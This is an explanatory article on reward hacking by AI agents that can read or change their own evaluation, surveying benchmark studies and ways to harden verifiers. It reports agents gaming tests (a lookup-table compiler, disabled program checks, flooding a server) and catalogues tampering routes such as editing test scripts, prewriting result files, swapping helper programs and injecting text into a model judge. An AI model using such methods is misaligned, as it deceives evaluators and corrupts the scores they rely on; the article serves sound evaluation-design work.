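# Reward hacking by AI agents with white-box access to their own evaluation

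## What white-box access is and why it weakens a verifier

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or a code editor. Companies and researchers measure what agents can do by setting them tasks in a prepared computer environment and counting how many they complete. People rarely have time to check every run, so they use a verifier, which is a program, another model or a fixed procedure that examines what the agent did or left behind and returns a pass or a fail. Reward hacking means getting a pass without doing what the evaluator intended a pass to require. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more of a numerical reward, but reward hacking also happens in tests that involve no training.

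How easily an agent can hack its reward depends a good deal on what it can access. With black-box access, it can use the system under test only from the outside, as a customer uses an online shop, by pressing buttons, filling in forms and seeing the pages that come back. With white-box access, it can also read or change the source code, the database, the files and sometimes the scripts that do the checking. Many setups fall between the two. In *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tests for chip designs, the agent can't read the correct reference design. It can debug its work against that design only through a simulation service that returns limited feedback, and it gets no feedback on its score.

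### A refund and one database field

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an agent can handle refunds in an online shop by having it refund one order. The intended criterion, which is what the evaluator means by success, is that the customer gets the money back through the shop's refund form. The form checks that the order belongs to the person asking, sends the money through the payment service, and only then sets the order's status field in the database to "refunded". After the run, the verifier reads that field and passes the run if the value is "refunded".

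This verifier works for an agent that has only the form. The agent has no other way to change the field, and the form changes it only after the money has been sent, so the field is good evidence of a payment. If the same agent is given a database login, the field is no longer good evidence, because the agent can write "refunded" into it directly with one command. The unmodified verifier then returns a pass, even though the customer has received nothing.

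A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a result that violates the intended criterion, and a false rejection when it fails a result that meets it. For example, if the shop updates the status field in a nightly batch, the field may still read "pending" when the verifier checks it, and the run fails even though the agent used the form correctly and the money is on its way.

The example is simple but realistic. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents. Its verifier compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final database and checks the agent's messages for required facts. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle. The run passes if the only change to the database is the return of that item to the right credit card and the messages contain two particular sums of money. *Reinforcing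 Real-world Service Agents* (2026) illustrates the database check of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, with an order whose status should read "refunded". τ-bench is protected from the shortcut because the agent can reach the database only through a short list of tools, such as one that returns delivered items, and has no command for writing an arbitrary value into an arbitrary field.

### Three sets of run histories

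A run history is everything that happens in one run, including the environment's starting state, each action, the final state and the verdict. The trajectory is the recorded part of that history, which is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. To state the argument in symbols, we define three sets of histories from all those that could conceivably occur on a task.

- *I* is the set of histories that meet the intended criterion.
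- *A* is the set of histories that end in a pass.
- *R* is the set of histories the agent can bring about with the access it has.

False acceptances are the histories in *A* but outside *I*, written *A* ∖ *I*, and false rejections are those in *I* ∖ *A*. Reward hacking is possible exactly when *R* contains at least one member of *A* ∖ *I*. The refund task has members of most of the regions:

| What happens in the run | Access it needs | In *I*? | In *A*? |
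|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the form, the money goes out, the field reads "refunded" | Form | Yes | Yes |
| The agent uses the form, the money goes out, the field still reads "pending" | Form | Yes | No |
| The agent writes "refunded" into the field | Database | No | Yes |
| The agent pays the customer directly, skips the ownership check and writes the field | Database and payment service | No | Yes |
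| The agent edits the checking script so that it always returns a pass | Verifier's files | No | Yes |
| The agent gives up | None | No | No |

Extra access adds histories to *R* and removes none. If *R*₁ is what the agent can reach with the form and *R*₂ is what it can reach with the form and the database, then *R*₂ includes every false acceptance in *R*₁ and may contain others. *A* stays the same, even when the agent edits the checking script. *A* consists of whole histories that end in a pass, so it already included the history in which someone rewrites the script, which did no harm while no agent could bring it about.

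A verifier is therefore sound only for a given *R*. *RECEIPT* (Lyu, Shieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in web security. Watching for script execution in a browser had been an adequate check on scanners that test a site from outside, but it stopped being adequate once the tester was an agent with the site's source code and a shell.

An agent's skill also matters, separately from its access. A weak agent may have a database login and never think of using it, so a verifier that looked sound for that agent can fail for a stronger one with the same permissions. Strictly speaking, the weak agent's *R* already contained the bad history, but an evaluator who has tested only with weak agents has no evidence about the parts of *R* that those agents never found.

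The evaluator can shrink *R* by taking away the login, or shrink *A* by having the verifier check the payment service's own records. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between reward hacking that comes from a flawed reward signal and reward hacking that comes from a loosely constrained environment, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The refund example fits both categories, because the verifier reads the wrong thing and the login should never have been there. Shrinking *A* may also make the verifier reject members of *I* along with the false acceptances.

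### Why the end state is not enough

The sets are defined over histories, although final states would be simpler, because an agent can reach a correct result by a forbidden route. In the fourth row of the table, the customer has the money, the field reads "refunded", and a search of the database would find nothing wrong. But the agent skipped the essential check that the order belonged to the person asking, and only the history shows this.

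This puts a hard limit on some verifiers. *Veritas* (2026) describes an agent task by its statement, the initial state of the environment, the trajectory and the final state, and points out that the benchmark fixes which of these its verifier may see. On τ²-bench, the verifier receives the messages and the database before and after. A verifier that receives only the final database must give the same verdict on any two histories that end in the same database. If only one of those histories belongs to *I*, the verifier must be wrong about one of them, however carefully it is written.

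Yao and colleagues noted that a pass on τ-bench, their own benchmark, may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation, because the agent might issue a return before the customer has confirmed it, which the shop's policy forbids. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often passing runs contain policy violations. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, and had a language model compare each full transcript with the written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes, depending on model and domain, contained a violation. Some agents broke eligibility rules, while others misstated the policy to the customer or claimed to have done things they had not done. Once Cao and colleagues stopped counting these runs as successes, no model succeeded in all four attempts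 on more than 24% of tasks.

Those percentages don't measure white-box hacking, because the agents had only the ordinary tools and many of the violations look like mistakes that the verifier didn't detect. The judge was also GPT-5, one of the three models under test, although the researchers examined 131 of the cases by hand. The result does show that *A* ∖ *I* can be large even on a benchmark with tight access, once *I* includes the rules about how to do the job. Agents can land in that region by accident, but an agent that optimises for passing has reason to look for it.

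### Earlier theory

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples of systems that satisfied the literal objective without doing what the designer intended. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues observed that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution like this, while a weaker one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer wanted. They also pointed out that designers often assume, without noticing, that the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification, an assumption that white-box access can make false.

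*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the agent observes, and describes two ways an agent can make them differ. It can interfere with the program that computes the reward, as when the agent in the refund task edits the checking script, or with the information that program receives about the world, as when the agent writes the status field. The paper distinguishes both from "gaming", where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward but leaves the reward process alone, as the Lego arm did. Agents of that time, according to the paper, mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. The evaluation group METR has since observed models raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, according to the US standards agency, NIST.

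*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward the system actually optimises, over a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and 2. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If the proxy counts the attic and bedroom, no change of policy has this effect, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

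Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. Over any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, other unhackable proxies always exist. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available, much as a verifier's soundness depends on *R*, and Skalse and colleagues concluded that in practice one must limit the possible policies or the optimisation. They added that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, and the same is true of an unsound verifier. A non-empty overlap of *R* with *A* ∖ *I* shows that a hack is possible, but not how often agents will use it. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, attempts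 to cheat showed no clear trend with capability.

But the 2022 definition is too lenient for someone reading a test score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checked answers, splits the pass rate *p* into the rate of correct passes, *p*_G, and the rate of hacked passes, *p*_H, so that *p* = *p*_G + *p*_H. The hacked share of the passes is *q* = *p*_H / *p*. If *p*_H rises and *p*_G falls by the same amount, *p* stays the same, so the reader cannot work out *q* from the score alone.

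Suppose an agent with only the refund form passes 50 of 100 runs, all with real refunds. With a database login it passes 90, but only 40 of those are real refunds, and in the other 50 the agent just wrote the database field. The score has risen while real refunds have fallen, so the two policies meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. If the 90 passes had instead contained 55 real refunds and 35 written fields, real performance would have risen with the score, and this pair of policies would not meet the definition. The reported 90% would still be badly wrong, with *q* at about 39%, so an evaluation has to count hacks run by run.

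### Whose intent defines cheating

Evaluators tend to say "cheating" where theorists said reward hacking or gaming. The word suggests intentional wrongdoing, but *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, defines it without reference to intent. It defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. It divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where the model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. For example, a model is gaming the grader if it crashes a server with a flood of traffic on a task meant to test whether it could exploit a particular vulnerability.

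This definition depends on "the violation of the evaluator's intent, not the question of the model's", in NIST's words. It doesn't matter whether the prompt forbade the action, or whether the model understood or should have understood that the action was unwelcome. Someone who reads that an agent completes 90% of refunds wants to know how it would do in a real shop. A score earned by writing the database field directly doesn't show that, whether the agent was scheming or thought the database was the proper tool. Such a score is also unfair to other agents, because one that keeps to the form and sometimes fails will score below one that writes the field every time, despite following the instructions more closely. NIST treats a model's readiness to violate the spirit of its instructions as an important but separate issue.

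AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK institute, defines cheating differently, as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that serves as a shortcut the task should not permit. AISI also applies the label without necessarily implying deceptive intent. If the refund task came with a database login and no explanation of what it was for, it would be debatable under AISI's definition whether writing the field falls outside the scope, but the case is clear under CAISI's.

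CAISI's definition seems better for judging a score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to prefer it. The paper argues that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the agent needs that capability to pass the test, and that ordinary searching or file reading can break this condition without breaking any rule. If *I* contains only histories in which the agent really used the capability, the condition is that every reachable pass lies in *I*. CAISI's definition requires the evaluator to know what the intent was, and if the evaluator never wrote it down, colleagues may disagree about it after the scores are in.

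### Why evaluators grant the access anyway

Withdrawing access works when the task doesn't need it. An agent can handle a refund without a database login, as in τ-bench. But if the refund form is broken and the agent has to find and repair the fault, it will need the source code, permission to change files and run the shop to test the repair, and probably a look at the database. The same access lets it write the field. Much of the work people most want agents to do needs this kind of access. In their search for security flaws in 50 web applications, Lyu and colleagues got 30 confirmed findings from an agent with source code and a shell, and none from three black-box scanners.

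A more general worry is that checking cannot keep up as agents gain tools. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, quote Lin, a former lead of the Qwen model team, who wrote that better tools make a model more useful but "also enlarge the attack surface for spurious optimization". They then try to prove this. They assume that an agent with *T* tools has at least *T* + α·*T*(*T* − 1)/2 aspects of quality to check, one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact, where α is the share of pairs that interact. Each aspect takes some minimum effort to check. If the total effort available grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects checked falls towards zero. With α at 0.2 and one check per tool, ten tools give 19 aspects and 53% coverage, and a hundred tools give 1,090 aspects and about 9% coverage.

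The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the share of interacting pairs stays constant as tools multiply and that every aspect needs its own resource-consuming check. The model also predicts only that agents will neglect whatever goes unchecked, which is milder than faking a result. Verifiers for single tasks may at least partly avoid needing more checks as tools multiply, because one well-placed check can cover many routes. If the verifier looks in the payment service's records to see whether the customer's money went out, and the agent cannot alter those records, then every method that only writes the field without sending the money fails, however many tools the agent has.

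## Stating what counts as success and checking that the tests can tell

An agent that can use only the refund form can still get an unearned pass without tampering if the verifier checks too little. Suppose the form lets the agent choose the amount, and the agent refunds only half the price. The order's status changes to "refunded", just as it would after a full refund, so a verifier that reads only the status passes the run. White-box access gives agents more ways to get unearned passes, so it makes sense to find the gaps in the verifier before granting that access.

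### A criterion and a panel of results

The evaluator can do much of this work before any agent runs. The first step is to write the criterion in enough detail that two colleagues would agree on whether a given result meets it. For the refund, it might read: "The customer who owns the order uses the refund form to get back exactly the full price on the card they paid with, and no other order changes."

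The evaluator then lists results that should pass, including correct ones that look different from the obvious solution, and lists near misses that should fail. A good near miss breaks only one clause of the criterion, so if the verifier passes it, the evaluator knows which check is missing. Finally, the evaluator builds each result by hand in a copy of the environment and runs the verifier on all of them.

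The table shows this for two verifiers. The field check reads the order's status. The payment check ignores the status and passes a run if the payment service shows exactly one payment of the full price to the right card and no other order has changed.

| Result built by hand | Should pass? | Field check | Payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, status "refunded" | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Full refund, status still "pending" | Yes | Fail | Pass |
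| Full refund, which the payment service splits into two payments | Yes | Pass | Fail |
| Refund of half the price | No | Pass | Fail |
| Full refund, plus a refund on another order | No | Pass | Fail |
| Nothing done | No | Fail | Fail |

The field check wrongly accepts two cases and wrongly rejects one. The payment check corrects all three errors but wrongly rejects the split payment, and the evaluator can fix this by comparing totals. Testing only near misses would not have exposed this error, because they should all be rejected, and even a verifier that rejects everything would get them right.

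*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for 2,910 short tasks on web pages. In one, the page shows three similar tables, and the agent must filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and click that table's Apply button. The agent fails if it filters the wrong table or selects the right filters without applying them. Each task's specification lists negative cases like these beside the success condition. A person also completed every task twice to check that it was solvable, and the researchers corrected the broken ones.

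### Task validity and outcome validity

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns precautions of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability the evaluator wants to measure. Outcome validity means that the verifier returns a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. The half refund breaks outcome validity. A task whose answer sits in a readable file breaks task validity, because an agent without the capability can solve it. A task on a website that is down also breaks task validity, because even a capable agent can't solve it.

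For task validity, the checklist recommends clearing leftover data between tasks, keeping the correct answers away from the agent, freezing the environment and, where possible, writing a program that solves each task automatically. It also recommends looking at outliers in trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

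The checks for outcome validity depend on what the agent produces. When a task changes files or records, the verifier should allow for every final state that a successful run could leave, and should also check what ought to have stayed the same. When the agent hands in code, the test inputs must be able to reveal mistakes. For example, the function ReLU returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a test that supplies only negative numbers would pass a program that always returns zero. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its random inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

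They applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity and seven had flaws in outcome validity. Some of the errors made agents look worse than they were. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, which lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 points. Shao and colleagues found a similar fault in the AutoLab benchmark, where inconsistent configuration files could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

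*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies all three parts of the checklist, including the third, on reporting, to a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The benchmark's designers closed shortcuts that a pilot study had exposed. They name the lack of a human baseline as the main remaining gap.

### An agent that does nothing

A do-nothing agent, which takes no action and returns an empty answer, costs almost nothing to run and should normally score zero. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

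The cause was a set of deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse and leave the booking alone, so the verifier passed any run that left the database unchanged. These requests made up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Another trivial agent, which prints the whole database, could pass the 2% of airline tasks whose verifier only searched the reply for a piece of database text.

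Other agents may have earned their passes on those 38% of tasks. An agent that looks up the fare rules and explains the refusal deserves its pass, but the verifier also passes an agent that crashed at the start. One repair is to require the agent to give the reason for the refusal, but a verifier that checks for a fixed phrase will reject an agent that gives the right reason in other words.

Empty answers have earned credit elsewhere too. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a language model acting as judge accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". Shao and colleagues describe a run on WildClawBench in which the agent read a book chapter it was supposed to summarise, then stopped without writing a summary. The empty submission received full marks, although the benchmark's validity check had flagged it as invalid.

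### The right effect without the intended flaw

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit publicly catalogued security flaws (CVEs) in web applications. Its verifier checks whether the agent has achieved a specified effect, such as taking the server offline. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to fix two of the verifier's checks.

In time-based SQL injection, an attacker inserts a conditional SLEEP command into a database query and learns from the delay whether the condition is true. CVE-Bench tested for this attack by looking for a SLEEP command in the database log. But the log contains the command even if the database never executes it, so an agent could pass by adding it anywhere in the query. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5 points.

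The other check tested whether the web application had contacted a forbidden outside server. Agents passed it so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could connect to the server themselves because both were on the same network. Success rates fell by 10% once the researchers blocked this connection.

In both cases, the verifier had counted something else as the attack. CAISI, a NIST centre, found a harder case in its non-public version of CVE-Bench. The agent was supposed to use a known flaw to send a specially formatted request that would put the server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. This had the required effect, but it gave no evidence that the model could exploit the flaw. CAISI found several models bypassing the intended flaw in this way across its 15 tasks,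 often through the same loopholes.

The evaluator has to either look for evidence of how the agent took the server down, such as a log entry showing that the request reached the vulnerable code, or block floods of data. A more accurate check on whether the server is down would not help here. A check on the agent's method would be too narrow if it accepted only the request format in the reference solution, because it would fail an agent that exploits the same flaw with a different request.

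Unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified uses tests to grade agents' fixes for real software bugs. In one task, a check inside the program was failing because of overlapping data. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead of removing the overlap, and the tests passed. CAISI found that o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with changes that clearly would not have worked as real fixes.

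### Patterns in the test that give the answer away

A verifier can compute a score correctly and still measure the wrong thing because of how the test generates its data. Shao and colleagues showed this with three probes they constructed for MLS-Bench, a benchmark in which agents write machine-learning methods. In each probe, the submitted code looks like an ordinary technique and reads no private file.

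One probe used a bandit problem, where a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and must balance trying new options against using the best one so far. The starting value, or seed, for the test's random number generator was a visible command-line setting. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round of data to within 10⁻¹². With that seed, it could reconstruct the hidden payoffs and choose the best option every time. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for a genuine method. The remedy is to draw seeds from a source the agent can't search.

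In another probe, the agent must work out from data which variables cause which others. The test happened to list every cause before its effects. The agent's code assumed this order and considered only earlier variables as possible causes, so it didn't have to work out the direction of causation, which is the hardest part of the problem. Its score rose from 0.018 to 0.639. Shuffling the variables removes this shortcut.

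The last probe measures speed. The test ran the agent's program three times as a warm-up and then timed it on the same inputs. The program stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed run only looked up an old answer, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Using new inputs for the timed run would prevent this, but they should probably keep the same shape, since a legitimate program may compile for that shape during the warm-up.

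The researchers built these three cases to test their auditing method, so the cases don't show how often agents find such shortcuts unprompted. The same audit found no misleading score in 139 ordinary runs on a smaller version of MLS-Bench. But someone reviewing only the submitted code could easily approve all three constructed cases. An evaluator can add similar submissions to the near misses by asking which facts about the data generator or the timer would make the task easy, then writing a program that uses them.

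### Held-out tests

How to tighten a verifier depends on what it checks. Tests the agent never sees are a natural choice for code, while comparing records before and after a run suits tasks that change an application's data. If the application's tools are faulty, the evaluator has to test them as well as the agent's work.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests can overstate. They set agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features that the written specification already requires, such as a database query that both joins tables and groups the rows. The measure is the gap

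Δ = *s*_val − *s*_test,

where *s*_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and *s*_test is the share of held-out tests.

Asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. Its "compiler" returned the stored output for each program, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because it selected for scores on the visible tests.

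Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined, as in one database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, though they acknowledge that the database agent wasn't gaming the tests. Either way, the visible score was misleading. The gap also tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

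Adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Additional visible tests therefore can't reliably replace hidden ones.

Honest work fails hidden tests when the tests require something the specification doesn't. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by including a reference program for each task that passes both sets of tests. This proves the tests can be passed, but another correct program might still fail them.

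Their case study of a separate C compiler shows how a small difference in what a hidden test requires can make it unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 built the compiler under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 valid test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, almost entirely because it silently accepted invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The standard collection contained no such programs. The failures were fair because the compiler gave no warning. But the C standard generally requires only a diagnostic message for such errors, so a hidden test that requires the compiler to reject the program would wrongly fail one that warns and still compiles it.

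### Comparing the application before and after

A verifier that sees the application's data before and after a run can check what changed and what stayed the same. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies programs of this kind that two DeepSeek models wrote for tasks in ordinary web services. It keeps each instruction and verifier fixed and varies the starting data. Each starting state has a panel containing a complete result, two failures and, usually, a permitted alternative.

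One task was to assign an item called Plot B3 to Rashida without changing its initial status. A model wrote a program to check the result when that status was "Active", and the program had that value written into its code. In the changed data, where the status started as "Dormant", the program rejected a run that correctly left the item dormant and accepted one that wrongly made it active. A second program for the same task read the starting status each time and judged every result correctly.

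Each model wrote 96 programs. On the original data, 89 of Flash's programs and 83 of Pro's judged the whole panel correctly, and 83 of those from Flash and 80 of those from Pro still did so after the data changed. On the changed data, the programs erred more often on valid results than on failed ones. Flash's programs did not accept 10.4% of valid results and accepted 2.1% of failed ones, while Pro's did not accept 11.5% of valid results and accepted 3.7% of failed ones. Programs newly written for the changed data still did not accept 8% to 9% of valid results, so outdated values explain only a small part of the failure to accept valid results.

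A verification program can judge every result in a panel correctly and still miss a condition. In a task about collecting certain files, one program judged all 12 panel results correctly but then accepted a result that left out a required file, because it did not check inside a nested list. Panel performance still helped predict whether the agent's work would be correct. Ning and colleagues let verification programs decide when an agent could stop work, starting from two saved points in each of 44 runs. Both attempts ended with correct work in 32 of the 33 runs where the program had made no panel errors, but in only one of the 11 runs where it had made at least one.

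Comparing states would not have exposed GPT-4o's flood of data, because the server ends up in the state the task requires. Comparing the whole database with a single reference copy catches more side effects, but it rejects every legitimate result that the evaluator didn't anticipate.

### Checking the tools against their documentation

All these checks assume that the tools work as documented. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this by turning each tool's documentation into a contract that a program can check. The contract states what must be true before a call and what the call should change. The program calls the tool in a fresh environment and compares the data before and after.

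In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, at least five of the 25 tools that change data did not work as documented. One tool is supposed to remove a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appears in listings. An agent that cancels the event correctly and then checks its work would have reason to think it had failed.

MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records, has a more serious mismatch. Its software reports to the agent that a write to a patient's record was "executed successfully" but never performs the write. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent is not told about it. The verifier then uses the success message as evidence. The published success rates on these tasks, which reach 71.33%, therefore measure only whether agents sent the right request.

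Repairing a tool can change the verdicts of a verifier that accommodated the fault. A τ²-bench tool for adding mobile data should refuse suspended lines, but someone had disabled that check. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent suspends a line, adds data and reactivates the line. The verifier passed all of them with the faulty tool and failed them all once the researchers restored the check. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often real runs are affected. An evaluator who repairs a tool should still run the whole panel again.

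The checking program is better at confirming suspected faults than at showing that a tool has none. It found only 11 of the 51 faults that the researchers planted in real tools, mostly because its test calls never triggered the others. It also flagged two of five correct behaviours that the researchers designed to look like faults. In one case, it gave a hotel-booking tool the same date with and without seconds, got identical bookings, and wrongly reported that the tool ignored the date.

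## Listing everything the agent can read or change

Testing the verifier on hand-built results shows how it evaluates different outcomes when unaltered, but an agent with white-box access may be able to change how it works. The evaluator therefore needs a list of everything the agent can read or change that could affect the score.

### Following the path from task to score

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six phases: setup, the agent's work, the handover of its result, the check, the collection of the score, and the release of logs or feedback. For each phase in order, the evaluator can list everything the verifier depends on that the agent could have written, and everything the agent can read that is meant only for the verifier. Some items are unavoidable, because the verifier has to read the agent's work. The rest are exposures, meaning score-relevant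 information or control that the evaluation mistakenly gives the agent.

Take the case of the broken refund form that the agent has to repair. The agent works as administrator in a container, which is an isolated environment for running programs. The container holds the shop's source code, its database and a simulated payment service. After the agent stops, a test script in the same container starts the repaired shop and requests a refund through the form. The script compares the recorded payment with a stored amount and writes "pass" or "fail" to a result file, which the evaluator's scoring program then reads. The list might begin like this:

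| Group | Item | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Application state | Payment records | Add a false payment for the test to find |
| Application state | Simulated payment service | Make it record the right amount whatever the form sends |
| Checking scripts | Test script | Make it always write "pass" |
| Checking scripts | Programs the script calls | Replace one with a version that reports success |
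| Checking scripts | Result file | Write "pass" in advance and make the test crash |
| Submitted artifact | Repaired source code | Include code that interferes with the test when the shop starts |
| Submitted artifact | Configuration files beside the code | Change how the test program behaves |
| Stored answers | Expected amount | Make the form pay that amount without calculating it |
| Stored answers | Project history | Copy a repair that the developers made later |

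An agent may be able to tamper with the application state that a verifier checks, even when the verifier runs elsewhere. In about 300 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, the verifier judges files or settings fetched from the computer the agent has been operating. The agent can create a file that passes the check without doing the required work. One test can also alter the conditions for the next. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent has to write a program that works in both Python and C. The tests run the Python version first and then the C version in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer.

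Checking scripts are the hardest to trace because they rely on other programs. In Terminal-Bench, the test script uses an ordinary download program to fetch an installer for the testing tools. If the agent has replaced the download program, the script receives a fake installer, which sets up a fake test program that reports success. The agent doesn't edit the test script, so an evaluator who listed only that file would miss this route. The safeguards in *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cover other things an agent can leave behind, including running processes, instruction files that a grading model might follow, and settings that hide some of the agent's edits from the program that collects them.

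An agent's submission can contain instructions that the verifier follows. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The verifier, which was isolated from the agent, applied the agent's changes and rebuilt the project from scratch. But those changes included a setting that turned off the check by Lean's kernel, the program that decides whether a proof is valid, so the verifier accepted an invalid proof. Zheng and colleagues also repeatedly found verifiers that opened agents' work in file formats that can run code when opened.

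Answers may be stored outside the answer file. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, where agents could search the project's version history to see how its developers had later fixed the bug. MLE-bench, which is built on Kaggle machine-learning competitions, splits public data into training and test parts with a fixed random seed. Anyone with the original data and the splitting program can repeat the split and recover the test answers, even if the evaluator protects its own copy. Answers can also be exposed in memory. Houlamy and colleagues cite a METR case in which a model inspected the running functions and retrieved an answer the scorer had already calculated.

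The safest assumption for a published benchmark is that the agent knows how the grading works. Houlamy and colleagues assume it knows everything except the hidden test data and the random values used to generate inputs, because it may have seen the rest in training or may find it on a permitted website. They also count the connection to the model's provider as a possible route, since the provider may offer web search and file storage through the same service.

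Some items on the list are dangerous only in combination. In the refund example, writing "pass" to the file in advance works only if the test can crash before overwriting it and the scoring program still accepts the file. Of the 419 hacking episodes that annotators labeled for Zheng and colleagues, 110 began with one weakness and ended with another. In 24 of the 110, the agent gained control of something the verifier trusted, and the score then came from an untrusted source. In another 21, the same kind of control caused a failure to count as a pass. The evaluator should therefore note beside each item what reads it next and what happens if that step fails.

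### BenchJack's eight flaw classes

BenchJack is an automated auditor for agent benchmarks, which Hao Wang's team at the University of California, Berkeley, presented in May 2026. The team drew on past cases of reward hacking to define eight classes of flaw:

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| No isolation between agent and verifier | SkillsBench runs its tests in the agent's container, where the agent can replace the test program |
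| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains the answers to 5,000 of its questions |
| Running the agent's text as code | AgentBench's database tasks execute certain answers as Python code, so an "answer" can rewrite the function that compares answers |
| Unprotected model judge | WebArena puts the agent's reply into the judge's prompt without marking it off, so the reply can tell the judge to mark it correct |
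| Weak text matching | On some WebArena tasks, a reply that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes because it contains the right one |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | FieldWorkArena checks that the last message came from the agent but ignores what the message says |
| Trusting output from untrusted code | FrontierSWE takes the score from a file that the agent can write in advance |
| Unnecessary permissions | AgentBench's database container can control other containers on the host computer, although it only needs to compare answers |

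An agent can exploit weak text matching and gaps in the scoring logic without white-box access, and a good panel of hand-built results should catch many of these flaws. Unnecessary permissions seldom break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws worse. For example, in AgentBench, an agent that gets its answer executed as code could then take over the host computer.

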